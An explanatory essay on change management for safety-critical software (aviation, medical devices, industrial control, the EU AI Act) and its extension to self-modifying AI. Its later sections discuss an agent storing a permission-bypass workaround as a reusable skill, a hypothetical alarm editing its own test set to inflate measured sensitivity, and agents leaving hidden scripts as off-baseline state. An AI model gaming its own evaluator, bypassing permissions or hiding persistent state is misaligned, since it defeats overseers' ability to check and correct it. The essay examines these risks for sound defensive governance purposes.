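# Change management for safety-critical software and AI, and how far it carries over to self-modifying systems

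## What change management does, and what makes a self-modifying system different

Change management is the procedure an organization uses to propose, assess, approve, test, release and record changes to a system. Makers of aircraft, medical devices, cars and industrial controllers have long followed written rules for it, because a fault in their software can injure or kill people and they keep changing that software after the product is in use. The rules differ in vocabulary and legal weight, but their core steps are much the same: recording the approved version, working out what a change affects, testing it, releasing it in stages, and keeping a way to restore the previous version.

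These rules were developed for software that people change, but some AI systems now change themselves. They store memories and skills that shape their later behavior, they train on their own output, and a few edit the code that selects which of their edits to keep. How well the rules work for such a system depends largely on what it can change.

### Why an approval covers one version

Regulators approve safety-critical software based on evidence that engineers collect on a particular version. Much of that evidence may still hold after the code changes, but developers need to show that it does. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is strict about this. Its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) says that after any change, even a small one, the developer should analyze the effect on the entire software system and then run enough tests to show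 that the untouched parts still work, because a small local change can have large effects elsewhere in a complex program.

The FDA supported this advice with an analysis of 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998. It attributed 242 of them to software failures, and in 192 of those (79 percent), a change made after the first version shipped had introduced the defect. The data are old, and they do not measure the risk of any single change, since software usually spends far longer in maintenance than in initial development and so has more time to pick up defects there. Still, even a perfect review of the first version would have missed most of the software defects behind those recalls.

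The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of an approval that rested on outdated evidence. Boeing gave the aircraft a new flight-control function, MCAS, so that it would handle like earlier 737s. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016 without updating the affected certification plans or notifying the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) office that oversaw its certification work. Staff in that office learned of the redesign only after Lion Air flight 610 crashed on October 29, 2018. A separate FAA group had let Boeing remove MCAS from the crew manual, unaware that Boeing was giving the system greater authority. FAA test pilots knew about the redesign because they took part in tests it affected, but they did not tell the other offices. A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed on March 10, 2019 (both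 dates are from the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). The unreported change only partly explains the crashes. The Committee also found that Boeing never shared a simulator result in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation.

Freezing the software would not have been safe either. The FDA notes that software can improve with age as developers find and remove hidden defects, although new defects sometimes cancel the gain. Change management is meant to let developers make these repairs without introducing new defects.

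### The working vocabulary, on one example

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a hypothetical alarm that detects when intensive care patients are deteriorating. Its software takes heart, blood pressure and blood oxygen signals from the bedside monitor and sounds the alarm when an AI model detects patterns that occur at the onset of instability. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data so that it raises fewer false alarms without losing sensitivity, the share of real deteriorations that it catches.

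The recorded, approved version of the alarm is the *baseline*, against which the manufacturer judges later changes. A *change impact analysis* identifies the parts of the system, hazards and earlier test results that a proposed change affects. *Verification* provides evidence that the output of each development phase meets the requirements for that phase. *Validation* provides evidence that the specifications fit users' needs and the device's purpose. For the alarm, verification would show that the sound starts within the specified time once the model's score crosses a threshold, and validation would show that nurses on a real ward get the warning early enough to act. If the specification set the threshold too high, the alarm could pass verification but warn nurses too late or not at all.

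(Machine-learning researchers often use "validation" for the data on which they choose among trained models. The FDA calls those tuning data and keeps the word for the sense given here.)

Verification and validation results form part of the evidence for a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A change can leave some steps of that argument unsupported, and the impact analysis identifies which ones.

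Retraining tends to change several performance measures at once, so the manufacturer also has to decide how much loss it will accept. A *non-inferiority margin* is the largest loss of performance, relative to a reference version, allowed in a test. Suppose the baseline catches 90 percent of deteriorations and the margin is 2 percentage points. The manufacturer must then show, allowing for sampling error, that the retrained alarm catches at least 88 percent. A *staged release* then puts the change into use in steps, perhaps starting with one ward, each going ahead only if the last went well. *Rollback* returns the system to an earlier recorded version. *Run-time assurance* uses a verified monitor and backup to take over from an unverified component before it can cause harm. In the alarm, a simple rule based on blood oxygen could trigger a warning whatever the model's output. A *predetermined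 change control plan* (PCCP), approved together with the product, lists future changes that the manufacturer may make without a new application.

### The main documents

Nine documents set most of the rules on these questions, and only two are binding law. *UN Regulation No 156*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers software updates in road vehicles and entered into force on January 22, 2021. *UNECE R156*, a guide by the vendor itemis, explains that a manufacturer cannot get a vehicle type approved without an audited system for managing its updates.

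The other binding text is the EU's AI Act, whose timetable has changed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the Act as applying in part now and in full from 2028. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the obligations for high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027 if the system is stand-alone and from August 2, 2028 if it is embedded in a regulated product.

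The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current version of its guidance on change plans, makes recommendations that are not legally enforceable, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes. But the plans themselves have legal effect under Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. It exempts a change from a new application if the change is consistent with a plan that the FDA has approved or cleared.

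The remaining six are voluntary, but regulators accept the older ones as evidence of good practice, and customers write them into contracts.

| Document | Field | Legal force | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aviation software | Industry standard; authorities accept it as one way to comply | Is the evidence for this software as rigorous as the consequences of its failure demand? |
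| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | Voluntary standard; regulators recognize it | Which tasks must a manufacturer carry out over the software's life, including maintenance? |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial control; parent of standards in other fields | Voluntary standard; regulators and contracts cite it | How dependable must a safety function be, and does a modification preserve that? |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Voluntary standard; carmakers commonly require it of suppliers | How does the maker keep electronic and software faults from causing harm? |
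| UN Regulation 156 (UNECE) | Vehicle software updates | Binding for type approval in countries that apply it | Which software runs on which vehicle type, and does an update affect the approval? |
| Change-plan guidance (FDA) | AI-enabled medical devices in the US | Non-binding, with a statute behind it | Which future changes can go ahead without a new application? |
| EU AI Act | AI systems in the EU | Binding, in stages until 2028 | What duties follow from a system's risk, and when does a change require a new assessment? |
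| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organizations that develop or use AI | Voluntary standard, open to certification | Does the organization manage its AI systems, and changes to them, in a planned way? |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Automated AI systems | Voluntary technical specification | Can a person or another system take control when needed? |

Every question in the last column presupposes somebody outside the software who answers it, whether a manufacturer, an auditor or a regulator.

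### Three dimensions of self-modification

A *self-modifying system* makes lasting changes to its own weights, code, memory, skills or tools. These systems differ widely, and *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes them along three dimensions.

- *Persistence* is how long the effects of an update last: one episode, later sessions, or later versions of the system.
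- *Mutable scope* is what the system can modify. At the narrow end are its outputs; further along come stored artifacts and model parameters, and at the wide end evaluators and update procedures.
- *Loop closure* is how much of the cycle runs without outside intervention, from generating tasks and obtaining feedback to selecting updates and committing them.

A system can be high on one dimension and low on another, and the dimensions do not measure intelligence. A chatbot that corrects itself within a conversation and then forgets the correction has almost no persistence. An assistant that keeps notes for years has high persistence but narrow scope.

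A mistake becomes a matter for change management when it persists. Gong and colleagues compare two coding agents that find the same way to bypass a permission. One gives an unsafe response and retains nothing. The other stores the workaround as a reusable skill, receives a high score for the task, and uses the skill again. A model trained on its work may then inherit the workaround. A version's *lineage* is all the versions, stored skills, data and successor systems derived from it, and an unsafe change can spread through the lineage even after someone has deleted the original.

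Their notation makes the process precise. The persistent state of the system at time *t* is

Sₜ = (Bₜ, Aₜ, θₜ)

where Bₜ is the computational substrate, Aₜ the stored artifacts (memory, skills, tools, workflows) and θₜ the model's parameters. An environment Eₜ supplies experience. The *updater* Uₜ is the component or process that proposes changes, and the *evaluator* Jₜ is the one that scores them and so decides which survive. A round of improvement then has three steps:

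1. From the state Sₜ and recent experience Xₜ, the updater Uₜ generates a set of candidate changes, Dₜ.
2. Selection, guided by the evaluator Jₜ, picks one candidate from Dₜ, written Δₜ*.
3. The system commits it: Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Δₜ*), where F is the operation that applies a change to the state.

Nothing here guarantees that Sₜ₊₁ is better or safer than Sₜ. The candidate did well under Jₜ, but anything Jₜ does not measure can get worse unnoticed.

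The parts of S also differ in how easily people can inspect and undo changes to them. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides an agent into five layers: pretraining, alignment training, the agent's written self-description, its memory, and changes to its weights. It rates each layer from 0 to 1 on mutation rate μ, effect on later behavior c, reversibility r and observability o, and combines the ratings into a "governance load".

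g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε)

with ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. A self-description that changes constantly scores only 0.02, because people can read it and restore it. Memory scores 0.61 and weight changes 0.90. Tallam chose these ratings to illustrate the idea and did not measure them, so the numbers carry little weight, but the reasoning holds for the hospital alarm, where a new threshold is plain to read and a new set of weights is not. The scheme has one drawback for present purposes. It puts the review loop into a single "mutation operator" with everything else that alters the agent, and so blurs the line between proposing a change and approving it.

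### The assumption that the updater and evaluator stay outside

Conventional change management closely fits Gong and colleagues' notation. The baseline is a recorded Sₜ, the engineers are U, and the test laboratory, review board and regulator together make up J. An approval is permission to carry out the third step.

U and J do change in conventional practice. Laboratories revise their test suites, and the FDA extends its validation requirement to software that automates design, testing or any other part of the quality system. But people make those changes, and the changes go through their own review. The software under test cannot change its own test. The same FDA document recommends "independence of review" because "self-validation is extremely difficult", referring to human developers who check their own work.

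In symbols, the assumption is that Δₜ* acts on S alone, so that Uₜ₊₁ = Uₜ and Jₜ₊₁ = Jₜ unless someone outside intervenes. The assumption fails for a *self-referential system*, which is a self-modifying system whose changes can reach the procedure that produces, tests or approves its later changes. The usual reference points are the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, and the more recent Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself. In a self-referential system, the whole configuration evolves, which Gong and colleagues write as Zₜ = (Sₜ, Eₜ, Jₜ, Uₜ). The evaluator Jₜ passes a change that helps to create Jₜ₊₁, which then evaluates the next change.

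When the system cannot modify J, a bad change that slips through leaves the test with its usual chance of stopping the next one. When the system can modify J and a bad change loosens it, every later candidate faces the looser test, and the record shows an unbroken run of passes. In Gong and colleagues' coding agent, keeping an unsafe repair skill affects later tasks, but revising the admission procedure so that new skills bypass security checks can affect many later updates. They conclude that a proposed update must not be able to modify or replace the authority that approves changes to evaluators or update procedures.

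### The hospital alarm in three forms

Suppose first that the manufacturer's engineers retrain the alarm. They collect new patient records, train a candidate, test it on held-out data, and ask a reviewer to approve the release. Between releases the alarm is a *locked model*, one that does not change in use. People use tools to update and evaluate the model, and no new version is released until they have done both.

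The self-retraining alarm removes the wait by gathering records from the ward every month, training a candidate, running a test that the manufacturer wrote, and installing the candidate if it passes. The FDA calls this kind of automatic updating "continuous learning", and its change-plan guidance covers both these devices and those that people update by hand. Loop closure is now high, but the mutable scope is limited to the model's parameters. People can examine the retraining and testing procedure once, in advance, and know that the same procedure will run next month. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the ordinary case, in which a fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a system without any recursion.

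A fixed procedure can still go wrong because the environment changes. If a nurse treats a patient because the model raised an alarm, and the patient then stays stable, the record may look like a false alarm. Training the model on enough such records makes it less likely to warn about patients like the ones it helped. A test built from the same records would not catch the fault.

The self-rewriting alarm can also edit its own retraining code and test. If dialysis patients account for most of its missed cases, it could classify their records as noisy and drop them from the test set, raising measured sensitivity from 90 to 94 percent. This would make no patient safer, and it could leave dialysis patients worse off if the next round of training optimizes for everyone else. The edit need not be malicious, and engineers also remove noisy test data, sometimes wrongly. But a reviewer who gains nothing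 from the higher score can ask the engineers why they removed it.

Such an alarm may fall well short of recursive self-improvement as Luo and colleagues define it. Under their definition, what a system retains from earlier improvements must make its next revision better, and the component that makes the revisions must use those gains to help produce its own next improvement. In the robotics studies they review, researchers have yet to isolate any gain from such recursion. The safety problem arises much earlier, because an alarm that never gets better at improving itself can still remove the dialysis patients from its test.

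## Recording the approved version: baselines in aviation software

If dialysis patients disappear from an alarm's test set, a reviewer can detect this only by comparing the set with an earlier copy that the alarm could not edit. Configuration management is the part of change management that keeps such copies and records which version regulators approved. Some of the most detailed rules for it are in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software that the US standards body RTCA published in 2011.

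### A change under DO-178C, step by step

Suppose an aircraft's software warns the crew when they descend below 500 feet with the landing gear up. Before anyone changes that software, the developer has to establish exactly what it consists of. The requirements, design, source code, executable file, test cases and test results each become a *configuration item* with its own identifier and version number. The developer also records the compiler and test tools, because a different compiler can produce a different executable from the same source code. *P1d.SCMP Sample* (2023), a checklist for reviewing configuration management plans, notes that each item should be identifiable without the tool that manages it. The records have to remain usable for as long as the aircraft flies, which may be longer than the tool is available.

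The developer then approves specific versions of these items as a baseline and protects the baseline from editing. Any change produces a new baseline linked to the previous one, so an engineer can trace the version in service back to the first.

*Traceability* links the system requirement to the software requirements, then to the code and the tests, and back again. Engineers can follow the links forward to find requirements that nobody has coded or tested, and backward to find code that no requirement calls for. A complete set of links does not show that the requirement is right, however. If 500 feet leaves the crew too little time to react, every link can still be in place and every test can still pass. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) separates the soundness of a check from the fidelity of the formal statement it checks against.

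Now suppose pilots report that the warning comes late after the altimeter briefly loses its signal. The correction goes through these steps:

1. *Problem report.* Someone describes the behavior and identifies the software version that showed it.
2. *Change review.* Reviewers assess the effect on requirements, safety and other items, then approve or reject the change. (Whether the regulator must also approve it depends on whether it counts as major or minor.)
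3. *Change control.* Engineers alter the affected items, give each a new version number, and repeat the affected tests.
4. *Status accounting.* The records show which reports are open and which baseline contains which correction.
5. *Archive and release.* The developer stores everything needed to rebuild and retest the software, and an authorized person releases the new version for production.
6. *Load control.* Whoever installs the software checks that it has the right part number, suits the hardware, and arrived undamaged.

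After that, the software stays the same until somebody loads another version, so a check at loading is enough.

DO-178C assigns each item to one of two control categories. Developers must identify, protect and retain the items in both, but only those in the stricter category, CC1, also need formal baselines, problem reports and change review. Test results, for example, fall into the lighter category, CC2.

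### Software levels and the amount of evidence

How much evidence a baseline needs depends on what could happen if the software fails. A safety assessment assigns the software a level from A to E, which determines how many of DO-178C's objectives the developer must meet. For some objectives, someone other than the author must check the work, which the standard calls independence.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Code that tests must exercise |
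|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or more work for the crew | 26 | 2 | No set requirement |
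| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No set requirement |

The largest step is from Level D to Level C, which adds 36 objectives. At Level D, developers mostly check the software against its high-level requirements, while at Level C they must also verify the detailed requirements and the source code. Going from Level C to Level A adds 9 objectives, but the number that must be met with independence rises from 5 to 30.

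The test requirement for Level A is demanding but practical. The landing-gear warning depends on two conditions, low altitude and gear up, and three tests can show that each one affects the result by itself. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

DO-178C's six configuration management objectives all apply at every level from A to D, although more documents fall under the lighter control category at the lower levels. A developer can test a minor function less thoroughly but still has to know which version is on the aircraft.

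### How EASA extends this to machine learning

Engineers can't trace each requirement to specific code in a neural network, because no particular weight implements a particular requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise is also of little use, since a single input can activate every part of a network and produce a score of 100 percent.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, responded with *learning assurance*, which shifts much of the evidence to the data and the training process. Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, sets this out for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The paper is a preview of future requirements and has no binding force. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA adds a second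 V for data and learning, which makes a W:

1. *Requirements.* The developer specifies what the model must do and its operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions, such as weather and image brightness, in which it must do it.
2. *Data management.* The developer collects, labels and cleans data, then divides them into independent training, validation and test sets.
3. *Training.* The developer plans the learning process, trains the model, and proposes bounds on how its performance will carry over to data it has not seen.
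4. *Verification of learning.* Engineers use the test set to check the trained model's performance and those bounds.
5. *Implementation.* They freeze the model and convert it to run on the aircraft's computer. If an optimization alters its behavior, the model goes back to the learning stage.
6. *Verification of the converted model.* They measure performance again with the test set and check that the model remains stable under small disturbances and robust in adverse conditions.
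7. *Verification of the verification.* They confirm that the data and tests covered the whole ODD.

Full coverage is hard to achieve. One method in the paper divides the range of each operating parameter into intervals and counts the data points in each combination of intervals. Six parameters with ten intervals each give a million combinations. For evaluating the trained model's performance, EASA anticipates coverage of every pair of parameters, which here means 15 pairs and 1,500 combinations in total. That is feasible, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when low sun, a wet runway and a dirty lens coincide.

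For configuration management, EASA asks for versioning, baselines, change control, reproducibility and archiving. It expects the configuration items to include the collected data, all three data sets and the tools that transformed the data. A copy of the weights alone would not be a sufficient baseline, because nobody could use it to reconstruct how the model was developed or what it was tested on.

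EASA also limits where developers can use these methods. For supervised learning, in which the model trains on labeled examples, it will initially accept no learned components at Levels A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled data, it will accept them only at Level D. EASA cites limited operating experience and a lack of methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives.

### The rules in preparation, and learning in operation

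EASA has begun to turn the concept paper into regulation. On November 10, 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act. The proposal deals with AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers both supervised and unsupervised learning.

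A second proposal, planned for 2026, would add this general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, including those on initial airworthiness, drones, air traffic management and ground handling. On September 10, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet published its responses or issued the second proposal.

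The joint industry standard is also unfinished. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing ARP6983/ED-324, which defines a development process for machine-learning components. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) lists it as being in open consultation in 2025. Tan says it is still a draft. As of October 2, 2026, EUROCAE's target date was December 31.

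Issue 02 largely excludes models that learn in operation. Its implementation step assumes that the weights will not change after training, so developers can turn them into constants and remove the parts needed only for training. The scope of NPA 2025-07 does not by itself rule such models in or out, because "supervised" and "unsupervised" describe how a model learns, not when it stops. But the terms of reference base the rulemaking on Issue 02, including its assumption of a frozen model. By contrast, Article 15 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn in use, and requires their developers to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. The hospital alarm had a similar feedback problem, because its successful warnings appeared as false alarms in its training data.

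In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. This training too can take place entirely before approval, for example in a simulator, and the developer then freezes the model. The proposed issue also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which has finished training before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. It treats the two as separate assurance problems. Existing approval methods can be adapted to learned AI, which corresponds to a locked model, because there is still one version to examine.

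### Why regulators want a fixed model, and what it costs

The main reason for freezing a model before approval is that evidence applies only to the version tested. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) notes that a model's behavior cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it. A model trained on new data therefore needs new evidence.

A simple calculation shows how much evidence an update can put in doubt. Suppose a model makes no errors in *n* independent trials. The highest error rate *p* still compatible with that result, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies

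(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without an error, engineers can claim an error rate below about 1 in 1,000. Tan points out that such guarantees hold only for the configuration tested and under the stated sampling assumptions. If the model then retrains itself, the results of the 3,000 trials apply only to the earlier version.

Mathematical proofs have the same limitation, since a proof about one set of neural network weights does not automatically hold for the next. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot be enough, because no finite test set covers a large input space. It cites Reluplex, a program that researchers used to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. The developer would have to run such proofs again after retraining.

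Accident investigators also need to know which model the aircraft was running. If every aircraft in a fleet of 200 learned from its own flights, there would soon be 200 different models, and a fault found in one might not exist in the others.

The objection to freezing a model is that conditions change over time and the training data stop representing them. EASA acknowledges this problem, which it calls model drift. For instance, a landing system trained on images of older runway lights might do worse as airports install LEDs. EASA's remedy is to record data in operation, look for drift, and address it. That can mean retraining the model on the ground and verifying the new version.

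Freezing a model works if its surroundings change more slowly than developers can retrain and verify it. Monitoring can readily show that the inputs look different, but someone has to establish the right answers to find out whether the outputs are now wrong. The delay seems worth accepting for runways and aircraft, since they change gradually and a bad update could affect a whole fleet. The case for freezing is weaker for an agent that defends a computer network, where new kinds of attack can appear within days.

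### What the baseline of a self-modifying agent would contain

The principle carries over easily enough to a self-modifying agent. The baseline should include everything that can change what the agent does and everything used to judge it. NASA already applies configuration management to tools and data as well as code. The list for an agent is longer than for a frozen model, and several items on it change while the agent is working.

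| Configuration item | What to record | Nearest counterpart in aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model files, numerical precision, training data | Frozen model and its data sets |
| Memory | Stored notes and the index that retrieves them | Data files loaded alongside the program |
| Skills | Code or instructions, and the task each came from | Source code, with its trace links |
| Prompts | Standing instructions, templates, the agent's self-description | Requirements and settings |
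| Tools | Versions, interfaces, permissions | Connected equipment and its interfaces |
| Evaluator | Test cases, test data, scoring code, pass marks | Test cases and test tools |
| Updater | Training code and the rules for proposing changes | Compiler and other development tools |
| Run-time settings | Hardware, software libraries, degree of randomness | Target computer |

The evaluator is easy to leave out of the baseline because it does not ship with the product, but nobody can interpret the scores without it. For example, the self-rewriting alarm's higher sensitivity came from a different test set.

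Software can easily identify versions by computing a digital fingerprint of each item, and then a fingerprint of the whole list, which changes whenever any item does. Approving them is harder. An assistant that saves 40 notes a day creates 40 new versions a day, and no review board can examine them all. Checking the version only at loading is not enough, because the agent departs from the approved version when it saves its first note.

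DO-178C offers two precedents for handling this. The first is its pair of control categories: an organization could put an agent's ordinary notes under light control, which identifies and keeps them, and require full review for changes to the evaluator. The second is *user-modifiable software*, a part of the program that an airline may change without going back to the regulator. The developer must build in protection that keeps the rest of the system safe even if the airline's changes are faulty, and the airline takes responsibility for what it changes. By analogy, an agent's memory could be the modifiable part, while its permissions, updater and evaluator are protected.

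The analogy holds only if the protection works regardless of what the memory contains. A note that a user prefers metric units is harmless in most settings, but the same file may also hold instructions for getting around a permission check, like the workaround that Gong and colleagues' coding agent stores as a skill. Those instructions may affect every later task, so sorting items by where they are stored will miss some dangerous changes. Enforcing permissions outside the agent is safer, because then no note can expand what the agent can do. The archive of baselines needs the same protection, because an agent that can rewrite it can erase the evidence of a change.

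### When a snapshot is enough

A snapshot is a saved copy of all these items at one moment. How fully it determines behavior depends on what else affects the agent. In simplified form,

behavior = f(S, E, r)

where S and E are again the agent's stored state and its surroundings, and r is the random choices made during a run. A complete copy of S identifies the version. To reproduce what that version did, an investigator also needs E and r.

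A frozen landing model is close to the ideal case for a baseline. It has no memory, runs on known hardware and, if its calculations are deterministic, always gives the same output for the same image. Even for such a model, EASA asks developers to assess the differences between the computers used for training and verification, because a different mathematical library can alter the results.

Agents usually depend on much more. A vendor that hosts the underlying model may replace it without changing its name. Search results, web pages and the outputs of other agents also change. When several copies of an agent write to one memory, a snapshot taken partway through an update may capture a combination of items that never ran together. Pausing writes and saving only between updates avoids this error.

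An organization can control some of the surroundings by hosting its own copy of the model, fixing tool versions and logging every response from outside. For the rest, it could follow aviation's approach to weather. Developers of a landing system leave weather out of the baseline but declare the range of weather in which the evidence holds, and the system monitors whether it is still inside that range. This seems workable for an agent with a fixed set of tools and a narrow task. The open internet can't be described by a similarly short list of parameters, so test results for an agent that uses it describe how a known version behaved during a particular period, and they become less informative as the sites and services it relies on change.

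Some of an agent's state can be stored in what looks like its environment. An agent may leave a scheduled script on a server, or instructions to itself in a shared document, and act on them weeks later. A snapshot of the agent's official memory would include neither, so two agents with identical fingerprints could behave differently. To find these items, engineers need a log of everything the agent has written, both inside and outside its own folders.

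## Deciding which changes need a new approval

Like the agent that saves 40 notes a day, an ordinary manufacturer changes its software too often to apply for a new approval each time. Regulators and standards bodies therefore set a threshold. The manufacturer makes and records changes below the threshold under its own procedures, but has to repeat some or all of the approval for changes above it. Setting the threshold too low overloads reviewers and discourages repairs, while setting it too high lets dangerous changes through without outside review.

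### Aviation: minor, major, significant, substantial

US aviation rules divide changes into minor and major. eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, part of the online text of the federal regulations, defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness. With a few exceptions, such as noise, every other change is major. A manufacturer can get a minor change approved under a method the FAA accepts before sending the agency any data. For a major change, it must supply the data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the requirements, and certify that it has complied.

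Much depends on what counts as "appreciable", which the industry has disputed. The FAA drafted guidance on the term in 2009, but AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010) reported that a trade association of parts makers complained that the draft seemed to add uncertainty.

The FAA keeps tightening its safety requirements, so a major change also raises the question of which edition applies. Under the *changed product rule*, the change and the areas it affects must meet the requirements in force when the manufacturer applies for approval of the change. The manufacturer can use older requirements if the FAA finds the change is not "significant". A change is automatically significant if it departs from the product's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. Even for a significant change, the FAA can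 make exceptions where newer requirements would be impractical or add little safety.

For the most extensive changes, called "substantial", the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate, as if for a new aircraft. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), a guidance document, describes these as changes after which most of the existing evidence no longer applies. The manufacturer proposes a classification, and the FAA makes the final decision.

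The guidance also requires manufacturers to group changes that depend on each other. Stretching the fuselage to carry more passengers adds weight and may require more thrust, so the FAA assesses all three together, but it would assess an unrelated cockpit upgrade separately. The FAA also adds up earlier changes, so if an aircraft has already gained 4 percent and then 3 percent in weight under the old requirements, a proposed 5 percent increase is treated as one of about 12 percent. A part can also be "affected" without being modified itself. For example, adding a fuel tank alters how fuel moves through the system, which can bring the existing tanks into the review.

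The review still covers only the change and the areas it affects. An earlier version of the rule required manufacturers to show that the whole changed product complied. FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* explains that the agency narrowed the requirement in 2012 to match what it had intended.

### Medical devices, industrial control and the AI Act

Most medical devices that need FDA clearance get it by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The manufacturer of such a device must submit a new application before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change to the device's intended use. Because the rule says "could", expecting a change to turn out well doesn't exempt the manufacturer from applying. The manufacturer makes the initial decision about whether an application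 is needed. If it decides against applying, it records its reasons in its own files, where an FDA inspector may later read them. Retraining the hospital alarm to reduce false alarms would probably require a new application, because it alters clinical performance, unless the FDA had approved the change in advance.

IEC 61508, the parent standard for industrial control, has more than two outcomes. Engineers start with an authorized request that states the reason for the modification and the hazards it may affect. They then carry out an impact analysis, return to the earliest phase of the safety life cycle that the modification affects, and repeat the phases after it. For a system that shuts off the gas when a burner's flame goes out, engineers return to the coding phase to fix a coding error. To allow three seconds for the shutoff instead of two, they return to the safety requirements. If the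 plant switches from natural gas to hydrogen, they start again from the hazard analysis, even if the code barely changes.

When engineers use an impact analysis to decide where to restart the life cycle, the amount of work depends on how deep the change goes rather than how many lines it alters. The weak point is the impact analysis. If engineers overlook a hazard, they restart too late and can complete the later phases without problems, never reconsidering that hazard.

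Under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if it stays with its current user. Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI or alter its intended purpose. Changes that the provider determined in advance are exempt. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains that a company that substantially modifies another's high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties.

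The test has little practical effect until the high-risk requirements apply. They will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027, 16 months later than first planned (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), and to AI in regulated products, such as the alarm, from August 2028. According to Modulos, a vendor of compliance software, systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until they undergo significant design changes, although those used by public authorities also face a fixed deadline. This gives owners of older systems a reason to avoid such changes, even when they would make the systems safer.

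A similar incentive may already affect medical AI. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write that the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell devices with static models. Their article is a commentary that gives no figures for how often this happens, and one author works for the device maker Philips. The incentive is still plausible, because manufacturers can avoid reassessment by leaving a model unchanged, even if it becomes outdated.

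ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organization, leaves each organization to decide which changes need a new approval. It requires organizations to plan changes to their management system, control planned changes in their operations, and review the consequences of unintended ones. They must also reassess risks when "significant changes" are proposed or occur, but the standard doesn't set a threshold for "significant". One certified company could treat a monthly retraining as routine while another sends it to a review board, and both could pass an audit.

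| Test | Trigger | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA: major change | An appreciable effect on airworthiness | Manufacturer, by methods the FAA accepts | Manufacturer must supply data and show compliance |
| FAA: significant change | New configuration or construction, or certification assumptions that no longer hold | FAA, after a proposal from the manufacturer | Change and affected areas must meet current requirements, with some exceptions |
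| FAA: substantial change | Most existing evidence no longer applies | FAA | New type certificate |
| FDA | Possible significant effect on safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | Manufacturer at first; the FDA can disagree | New application |
| IEC 61508 | Any effect on functional safety | People the organization authorizes, using an impact analysis | Return to the earliest affected phase and repeat those after it |
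| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | Provider at first; authorities can disagree | New conformity assessment |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No set threshold | The organization | Planned and controlled change; new risk assessment if the organization considers the change significant |

In most of these cases, the party that would pay for a new approval is also the first to judge whether it needs one.

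### How MCAS gained authority

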